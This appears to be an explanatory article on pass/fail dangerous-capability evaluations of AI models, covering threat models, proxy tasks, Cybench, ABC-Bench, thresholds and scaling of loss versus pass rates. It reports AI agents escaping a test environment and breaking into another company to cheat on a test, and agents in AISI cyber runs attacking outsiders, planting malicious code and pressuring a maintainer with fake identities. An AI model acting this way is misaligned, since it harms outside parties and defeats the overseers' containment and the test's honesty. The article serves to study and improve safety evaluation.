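# Pass/fail evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities: design, thresholds, uplift and saturation

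## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why is it read as yes or no?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on the most capable general-purpose models, usually before release. Most consist of tasks that a model either completes or does not, so each attempt is recorded as a pass or a fail. Evaluators then use all the results to answer a second yes-or-no question, whether the model has the dangerous capability. Companies and governments partly rely on such tests when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed.

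Most of the testing falls into three domains. In biology and chemistry, evaluators test whether a model could help someone make and use a weapon; company policies often group nuclear and radiological weapons with these. In cyber, they test whether it could carry out or assist serious attacks on computer systems. In AI research, they test whether it could do the work of the people who build AI models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes this third domain because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other dangerous capability very quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, covers the same domains and says some developers also test whether models can deceive people and undermine human control.

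### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Whether a model can do a harmful thing, whether it would, and whether a user could get it to are separate questions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) compares the model to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, because the robber is honest and does not steal, or because the robber is in jail. Infancy stands for a lack of capability, honesty for a good propensity (what a model tends to do when it has the choice), and jail for safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers or monitoring of its users.

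The distinction matters because a well-behaved model can look like an incapable one. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal during a test counts as a failure unless someone notices. Such a failure is not reassuring, because the refusals can be bypassed. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that users can often "jailbreak" a model, which means talking it out of its refusals, and that anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove the refusals altogether. Evaluators who want to measure capability therefore try to use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. They also work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget and further tuning to bring out a model's best performance. Outside evaluators do not always get such access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues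 (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that those who can test only the public product may mistake its guardrails for the limit of the model's ability.

A single event can involve all of these at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, treats the incident as a case of dangerous capability and misalignment converging. Breaking in took cyber skill, doing so to cheat showed a propensity nobody had asked for, and the isolated environment was a safeguard that failed. The primer also points out that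 a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, since even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if it obeys a malicious user.

### From a research proposal to company policy

The idea in its present form dates from 2023. Researchers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed adding tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They separated dangerous-capability evaluations from "alignment evaluations", which test a model's propensity to cause harm. They listed nine capabilities to watch, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, manipulation, AI development and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running). As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a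 model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Because the rule assumes misuse or misalignment, it is reasonable to test capability on its own.

The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, while OpenAI and outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cyber operations and on purchasing certain chemicals. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) then argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that risk assessments drawing on these evaluations should determine whether a developer releases a model, and with which protections. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues published the work on dangerous-capability evaluations that Google DeepMind's researchers now cite when they define the term.

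In their 2023 proposal, Shevlane and colleagues asked "to what extent" a model could cause extreme harm. They wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could see a model approaching dangerous levels of capability, and numerical scores where practical. Little in the proposal called for a yes-or-no answer. The definition had shifted by 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, described a dangerous-capability evaluation as a way to assess whether a system is approaching or has passed a given capability threshold.

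A type of company policy came in between. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. These policies centre on conditional commitments. In Karnofsky's form, if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. His example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. The level of ability named after the "if" is a capability threshold, the point at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards or a new assessment of the risk.

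The form was politically attractive because people who expected dangerous models within a year or two and people who never expected them could both agree to it. The second group would face little burden beyond the testing. Karnofsky, who developed the idea in 2023 with the evaluation group METR, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal was to press companies to have mitigations ready in time.

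But the condition in an "if" clause is either met or not. Somebody has to decide whether the safeguard is due, and knowing that the model has moved some way along a scale does not settle that. So the tests became pass/fail, like the commitments. Companies softened the cutoff by adding a "buffer" that triggers the safeguards when results suggest the threshold is near, but the buffer is still a cutoff, only an earlier one.

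Anthropic has since loosened the scheme it introduced. In its February announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The current version still names thresholds but does not specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. Instead, it recommends that developers make an overall argument for safety.

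### The inability argument

For the first couple of years the yes-or-no reading caused little trouble, because the answer was nearly always no. "Can't do it, so safe to release" is roughly how Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the companies' reasoning. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument, and define inability strictly, as holding "even absent any safeguards". They observed in late 2024 that developers largely relied on it, often without spelling it out. In full, it runs as follows:

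1. A threat model states who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help.
2. The help in question requires a certain skill.
3. Evaluators choose a proxy task, a safer task that needs the same skill and is easier than the harmful one. Any model that could give the harmful help would therefore pass it.
4. The model fails the proxy task, even after serious elicitation.
5. So the model lacks the skill, and it cannot give the harmful help.

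Goemans and colleagues work through a cyber case in which the threat is a technical non-expert who, with a model's help, performs like a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They use security puzzles as proxy tasks and treat a score no higher than an apprentice's as evidence that the model can't provide this help. They start with the least demanding attacks because they reason that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

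The argument holds if its premises are true. If doing the harmful task requires being able to do the easier one, then failure at the easier task rules out the harmful one. Using a result to conclude that a model is below a capability threshold is called a rule-out. Most of the dispute is about step 4. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a failure never sets an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators have elicited its best performance. They say a pass does set a lower limit, since it shows that the model can do at least this much.

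*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits a researcher named Righetti with the point that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe as far as that danger goes, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The test may be much easier than causing the harm. For example, a model may be able to answer questions about biology but not to guide a non-expert through making a weapon. Concluding from a result that a model is above a threshold, which is called a rule-in, therefore requires a test about as demanding as the harm itself.

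Few such tests exist. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, novices would try to make an actual weapon with and without the model, which he says is obviously out of the question. Even safe approximations are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly settled for cheap tests that are strictly easier than the real task. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that these tests could provide reassurance at the time but might not as models improved, and suggested keeping a few very hard "limit evals" for key decisions. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has also asked for evaluations that can rule serious risks in as well as out.

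### The same reasoning in a school

Suppose a school adopts a conditional commitment: if an AI model can write a history essay that would earn a pass, pupils must write their essays in class, under supervision. Marking essays takes time, so the staff begin with a proxy task of 100 short-answer history questions.

The first model answers 6 of the 100, so its pass rate, the share of tasks or attempts that a model passes, is 6%. A writer who knows so little history could hardly produce a decent essay, so the staff rule the capability out and change nothing. A year later another model answers 97. The staff can no longer rule the capability out, but they can't rule it in either, because a model could remember dates well and still write poor essays. To rule it in, the teachers would have to mark essays by the model without knowing who wrote them. Two newer models then score 98 each. The test has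 reached saturation, meaning that the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. One of the three might write far better essays than the others, and the staff couldn't tell from the scores.

The model's developer, meanwhile, has been tracking loss, a continuous measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each word, or piece of a word, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did come, averaged over a long text. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in ten gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of one in two gives about 0.7. Suppose the model's probability for the right date in some sentence rises from 1% to 20% while a wrong date stays on top at 40%. The loss has fallen a good deal, but if the model always gives its top answer, it still fails the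 matching quiz question.

### Three things called binary

People discussing these evaluations use "binary" to describe the score on one task, the verdict on whether a threshold has been reached, and sometimes the capability itself. The score and the verdict are binary for different reasons, and the capability may not be binary.

A task's score is binary because the marking scheme gives no partial credit. A model that completes nine of ten steps but fails the last gets the same score as one that never started. The pass rate over many tasks or attempts is more graded, but only as finely as the tasks allow.

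The verdict on a threshold is binary because the policy allows only two responses, but the evidence often supports neither verdict. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers announced either that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that it had set off an early warning, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Someone who saw only the safeguards might think the tests had found the dangerous capability. The verdict also depends on whose threshold is used. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares company policies on cyber risk and finds that the same capability can meet OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's is defined by what the model can do and Google DeepMind's by the additional harm to expect.

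The capability seems better described as a matter of degree that also depends on who is using it. The CSIS primer compares what an attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. Each would-be attacker already has some rungs, such as money, training, equipment or access. AI adds more, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. A model that can explain why an experiment failed may help a trained biologist with a laboratory a great deal and someone without a laboratory hardly at all, but its score on a troubleshooting test is the same in both cases.

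## How is a hazard turned into a task that can be scored?

Designers of dangerous-capability evaluations start by writing down a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen. They look for the steps that stop most would-be attackers and choose a safe task that requires the same skill. They then decide what counts as success, give the task to people for comparison, and try to keep the questions and answers private.

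### The threat model and its bottlenecks

The danger depends on the user as well as the model, so a threat model has to name an actor. A CSIS primer compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with a gate at the top, which marks the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. It recommends that evaluators state the harm, the actor, the bottleneck the model removes, and what changes as a result, such as the speed of an attack or the expertise it requires. They should also state which physical constraints remain and whether the same capability helps defenders.

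What is worth testing depends largely on the bottleneck, the step that stops most actors. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so a quiz about enrichment would miss the bottleneck. A test on a computer can cover most of the steps to harm in cyber, where whole operations take place online, but much less in biology, where the steps require materials and a laboratory.

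*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of biology tasks from the research group SecureBio, recommends basing threat models on past bioterrorist attempts as well as on what new technology might allow. It also recommends matching each task to one step on a route to harm, so that a set of tasks can show how far along the route a model could get. Its three tasks cover designing DNA fragments, getting past a supplier's safeguards, and assembling the fragments with a robot. The paper acknowledges that other steps remain untested.

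In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) fault earlier tests for neglecting the parts of the threat chain that aren't strictly biological and for ignoring differences in ability between adversaries. They divided their own threat model into categories, then elements, tasks and finally queries, and produced 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats.

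### Choosing the proxy task

The evaluators now know which skill matters, but they usually can't test it directly. They can replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one, a real company's network with a simulated one, or an experiment with a written question about it.

Ackerman and colleagues think that replacing a dangerous organism with a harmless one in a test can mislead. There is generally less public information on laboratory work with a recognised weapons agent than with a common laboratory bacterium, and much more on its history as a weapon. A model trained on that material might do better or worse with the dangerous organism than the test suggests. They therefore named real agents in their prompts, and reasoned that this revealed little because the prompts come without an answer key.

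Replacing an activity with a question can change which skill is tested. The biochemist Steph Batalis, who treats evaluations as experiments, gives a simple example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026). Picking the capital of Laos from a list of Vientiane, London, Paris and Rome is much easier than naming it unaided. In her second example, which is closer to the hazard, some tests require a model to find errors that the test's writers planted in a published laboratory protocol. Success at this is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

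In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) make a similar complaint about ProtocolQA, a widely used test of this kind. They doubt that planted errors resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The problem is general. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, a model's score on some cybersecurity questions helps predict its score on others from the same set, but nobody knows how well it predicts performance in a different context.

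### Four formats

The scoring rule depends on the format, and the more realistic formats mostly cost more.

| Format | Cost and speed | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Cheap and fast; a program compares answers with a key | Low: the model only has to recognise the right answer |
| Open answers graded by rubric | Slow and expensive with expert graders, cheaper with an AI grader | Moderate: the model has to produce a plan, but nobody carries it out |
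| Agent tasks with an automatic checker | Expensive to build, cheap to repeat | Higher: the model uses tools and has to get a result, in a simplified setting |
| Expert red-teaming | Slow, expensive and hard to repeat | High as a picture of an attacker's behaviour, though usually without the physical steps |

In red-teaming, people play the attacker. Ackerman and colleagues use a definition that covers any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose measured results are used to improve defences. An expert can follow up a promising answer or change tactics when one fails, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But two experts may take different approaches, which makes it hard to compare results across models. Developers' reports don't always give the details needed for comparison, and Ho and Berg list who did the red-teaming among the details that would be useful to know.

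Companies have relied heavily on questions with fixed answers. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They see advantages in the format because it allows comparison over time and between companies, and because readers can usually inspect sample questions.

### Writing hard questions: the Virology Capabilities Test

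Such questions vary widely in quality. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark is a multiple-choice set on hazardous biology, chemistry and other subjects. Ho and Berg found that many of its questions read like a science quiz. They suggest this is because its designers wanted it mainly for research on making models "unlearn" dangerous information.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is harder and closer to laboratory work. Its questions are about troubleshooting complex virology protocols and often combine text with images. The question writers aimed for practical relevance and for answers that can't be found online. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rarely write down.

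Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, which suggests that the question writers succeeded in making the answers hard to find by searching. A model can beat the experts' average and still get most of the questions wrong. Experts can also score low because they disagree with the answer key, so on a test this hard it matters a lot that other specialists check the answers.

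Ho and Berg consider this test substantially more informative than the other common ones. They think a model that beats the experts on it lends special credibility to the worry about amateurs. They are still wary of inferring uplift from questions and answers. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search, and a quiz for models involves no people.

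### Checking the deed itself: Cybench

In cybersecurity, a program can often check whether the model completed the task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams exploit weaknesses in a computer system to obtain a secret string of text, the flag. The flag is very hard to get without breaking in, so comparing the model's answer with the flag can replace an expert judge.

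The model receives a description of the goal and some starter files, and works in an isolated Linux environment. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses its next command, repeating this until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. In one task the model can study a copy of a website's code, but the copy contains a dummy flag and the real one is on a separate server, so the model has to carry out the attack to get it. A correct flag scores 1 and anything else scores 0, although Zhang and colleagues also divided the tasks into subtasks for partial credit.

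A score of zero doesn't measure a model's ability if the task is broken. Many competition puzzles are so complex that other people can't get them to run, or can't solve them once they do. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a solution script for every task, and automated checks run these scripts to confirm that the tasks still work.

Each puzzle's difficulty rating was the time the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without help from subtasks, the models of 2024 solved nothing that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. Models have improved quickly since then. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government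 body that tests advanced models.

The score still depends on how many submissions and runs the model is allowed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used 39 of the Cybench tasks, allowed three submissions per attempt, and averaged the pass/fail results over three separate runs. A model that captures a flag in two of the three runs gets 0.67 for that task. Under a stricter rule of one submission and one run, the same model would get either 0 or 1 for the task, and its overall score might be lower.

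Capture-the-flag puzzles are also simpler than real attacks. Each typically tests one skill in a self-contained setting, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, while a real intruder may have to exploit several weaknesses in sequence. They argue that carefully chosen puzzles can still be effective proxies, and some of theirs involve weaknesses found in real software.

### A computer score checked in a laboratory

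In ABC-Bench, the closest equivalent to capturing the flag in a cybersecurity challenge is writing a script for a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. The script has to make the robot join pieces of DNA by a standard technique. The model has a command line, software libraries, web search and a simulator for testing the script. A grading program then checks whether the script runs, loads the right equipment, transfers the right volumes and incubates the mixture correctly. The script earns part of the score for each criterion it meets.

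A script could meet all these criteria and still fail on a real robot, so Liu and colleagues tested some on one. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that did well on the task and could interpret photographs. A human assistant gave it the instructions for a commercial DNA-assembly kit, webcam pictures of the robot, and the positions and starting concentrations of the liquids. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the script. When the robot's software rejected a script, the assistant passed the error message back and the model corrected its mistake. The assistant made no other changes. In all three runs, sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly.

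The success rate was higher in the laboratory than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its own work when it had only the simulator, whereas in the laboratory somebody kept showing it the errors until none were left. If so, the computer score understated what the model could do with a little help from a person. The evidence is thin because it comes from three runs with a commercial kit and a robot that somebody else had set up. But unlike a purely computer-based test, a laboratory check can reveal whether the computer score is too high or too low.

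### Grading open answers

A simulator can't run a laboratory protocol written in ordinary prose. Ackerman and colleagues consider long, open-ended answers unsuitable for automatic grading, and had 15 experts rate 942 responses from a single model. The panel included microbiologists and people who study covert operations by terrorists and states. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety. They also estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each response instead of looking elsewhere, which can't be determined from an answer key.

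Scoring by panel takes a lot of labour. The panel produced at least 3,000 sets of ratings for one model. Before it could start, the researchers had to remove nonsensical responses by hand, including a few in which the model had misread the name of a bacterium as Brussels sprouts.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the policy institute RAND tried to reduce the cost of grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They had 11 models write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques and built an automated grader to mark them against a rubric. In preliminary tests, the grader scored responses about as well as human experts did, but they want a more rigorous study before anyone draws firm conclusions. They also found it difficult to write rubrics that account for the order of steps, which is a serious weakness because a protocol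 with the right steps in the wrong order may be useless.

A grader that always agreed with the experts would still miss whatever they miss, and even an expert can't tell for certain whether a protocol works by reading it. Liu and colleagues prefer to have a program check what the model has made, because they consider grading by people or other models too subjective to reproduce. This works well for scripts and DNA sequences, but it limits what an evaluator can test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do most of what ABC-Bench requires by writing code.

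### The human baseline

A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret until people have attempted the same task. To get this human baseline for ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had at least two years of Python programming experience and either a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience. Each had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The researchers forbade AI assistance and checked screenshots to enforce this. In total, the biologists spent 175 hours on the three tasks.

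Their average scores were 33% for designing DNA fragments, 22% for getting past the safeguards and 20% for programming the robot. All eight models outperformed the median biologist on the tasks they didn't refuse.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their test didn't bring out the biologists' best work. It compared models with biologists who can program, in a format that suits the models. Several of the biologists' submissions contained coding errors, and a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing a program. Feedback between tasks might also have led the participants to spend more time checking their answers, but they got none. People need elicitation too, and a baseline without it makes the model look stronger relative to experts than it is. There is also no agreement on who counts as an expert.

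Cybench uses a different sort of baseline, the time the fastest team in a competition took to solve each task. This is a demanding standard and a poor guide to how an average security professional would do.

### Keeping the items private

If a model has seen the answers during training, it can pass without having the skill. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk in Cybench by choosing recent puzzles, nearly half of which were released after the training cutoff dates of most of the models they tested. This protection is temporary because Cybench is public and later models train on later data.

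Evaluators also keep material private to avoid helping attackers. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for their most sensitive task, and Ackerman and colleagues don't name the model they tested because it rarely refused.

Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Ho and Berg cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which described a trial of how much the model helped people plan a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. The threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be 125%, but the report didn't explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help attackers, but they doubt that the range of possible scores would.

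Since the break-in at Hugging Face, evaluators also have to think about protecting the answers from the model under test.

### What the proxy leaves out

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism object that these tests omit what makes a weapon hard to build. Ho and Berg discuss two of their arguments. One concerns the physical skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, which a written test can't measure. The other is virologists' point that making a synthetic virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

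Trials with people partly support the sceptics. CSIS describes one in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people with only the internet. But when 153 people worked in a real laboratory, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task.

Ho and Berg nonetheless think the sceptics may overstate their case. Expert virologists don't seem to treat hand skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and some tacit knowledge isn't physical, so a written test can measure it. Many people also already have access to a laboratory. Automation further complicates the sceptics' argument, because the robot in the ABC-Bench experiment did the handling that would otherwise have taken practice. An attacker who lacked the skill would still need to get the robot.

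The tests also leave out intent, mostly by design, since the threat model assumes someone who wants to do harm. But determination affects what people can do, and Ho and Berg note that real attackers may have more time, motivation and grit than volunteers in a study. Because the tests assume an attacker, their scores can't show how likely an attack is.

One reply to the sceptics uses the inability argument. A skill can be necessary for an attack without being sufficient, so leaving equipment and manual skill out of a test makes a pass weaker evidence of danger but doesn't weaken the evidence from a failure. Ho and Berg accept this, and treat a low score as a good indication that the model adds little risk and a high score as "highly ambiguous". In 2025 they therefore concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic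 was largely right to take precautions because nobody could rule it out.

But the reply only works if the tested skill is necessary, and the ABC-Bench baseline is a reason to doubt that it is. The biologists averaged 33% on designing DNA fragments in code, more likely because they don't usually do it by programming than because most of them can't design fragments. A model could fail a proxy for a similarly incidental reason. An attacker might also be able to avoid the step, as when the test is to find errors planted in a protocol whose correct version is public.

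### Containing the test

Evaluators make cyber tests realistic by giving the model what an attacker would have. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and had tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the AI agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full ability.

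AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

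The agents used the internet access that AISI had given them rather than breaking out of their isolated environment. Nobody had told them not to use that access against outsiders, and no system was monitoring the runs for this sort of behaviour. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

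Part of the cause was faulty test design. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into thinking it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents did so even when they had the instructions they needed. CSIS describes something similar at OpenAI, where models given accidentally impossible tasks were coordinating exploits weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Checking that a task is solvable, as Cybench does with solution scripts, is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to avoid misleading scores of zero.

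The incident also spoiled the measurement. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent trials.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI would add monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions during the run. It would also redesign its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, with extra checks that the intended solution works. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity.

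Other organisations were making similar changes. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some of its training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to limit its permissions and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

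Under tighter controls, an agent may fail at a task where a real attacker with more access would succeed. AISI hopes to limit this problem with fine-grained network controls, which restrict what an agent can reach without cutting it off from the internet.

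## Why do pass rates move differently from a continuous loss?

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss closely before it finished training the model, but forecasting which tests the model would pass was much harder. A model family's pass rate on a demanding test can stay near zero for several generations and then climb most of the way to the maximum in one or two, even if loss has been falling steadily. This is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations because a series of zero scores looks the same whether the capability is far off or will appear in the next model. Much of the difference between how loss and pass rates move comes from how evaluators score the test, and researchers have had some success in removing it.

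### How loss is calculated

The full name of the loss in the school example is cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the true ones. If p(v) is the true probability of a token v and q(v) is the model's, the loss at that position is

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers give the token that did come next a probability of 1 and every other token 0. That leaves only −log q for the one token, and they average this over a long text that the model did not see in training. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss and carries the same information. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

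When developers increase a model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, the loss tends to follow a power law. For size, a simple version is L = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. If α were −0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about a fifth lower. These "scaling laws" are empirical, but they have held well enough for developers to plan around them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

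Loss changes more smoothly than a pass rate partly because it has no cutoff. Doubling the probability of the right token lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, whether the probability rises from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, even though at 2% the model would still almost never choose the token. Loss is also an average over a vast number of tokens, so a sudden improvement in one narrow skill barely changes it, and many such improvements at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

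### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 30 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently, and a model must get every step right to pass. If the model gets each step right with probability p, its pass rate is p³⁰. The loss per step is −log p, so the pass rate also equals exp(−30 × loss).

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
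| 80% | 0.223 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 97% |

If a model must get all 30 steps of a task right to pass, raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 90% halves both the loss and the number of mistakes, but the pass rate barely rises. At 80%, the model would have an 88% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% then takes the pass rate from almost nothing to about three-quarters.

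The longer the task, the more accurate a model must be on each step before its pass rate starts to rise. A model that is 80% accurate per step would pass a 5-step task about a third of the time, but it would need 99% accuracy per step to pass a 300-step task even 5% of the time. Two tests of the same skill can therefore show the sudden improvement in different generations of models just because one test has longer tasks.

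### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jumps like this attracted attention before anyone used the arithmetic to explain them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. This suggested to safety researchers that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

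In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. They started from a smooth power law for loss, converted it into the probability of getting one token right, and raised that to the power of the answer's length, as in the 30-step example. The resulting curves looked much like the published emergent abilities, even though the underlying loss fell smoothly.

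Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this measure, which is close to the column of wrong steps in the table, the models improved smoothly with size.

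They also kept the all-or-nothing score and generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions can't distinguish a pass rate of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, and their accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. The original tests were too small to detect the small models' low pass rates.

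The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In another researcher's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One requires the answer to match the target exactly. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. This second metric can produce a jump even when the task has only one step. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which in the two-option case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

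Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, not that language models can't have any. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the notion of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but that other discontinuities persist. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, with some runs acquiring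 the ability and others not. Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a hypothesis that would make some jumps real. Predicting text may consist of many discrete subskills, and a task that needs a particular combination becomes possible only when a network has learned every subskill in it.

So a sudden rise in a pass rate is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But the experiments don't establish that every dangerous capability will arrive gradually, because they covered arithmetic, BIG-Bench tasks and images, and none involved an agent working through a long hazardous task.

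### When the steps depend on one another

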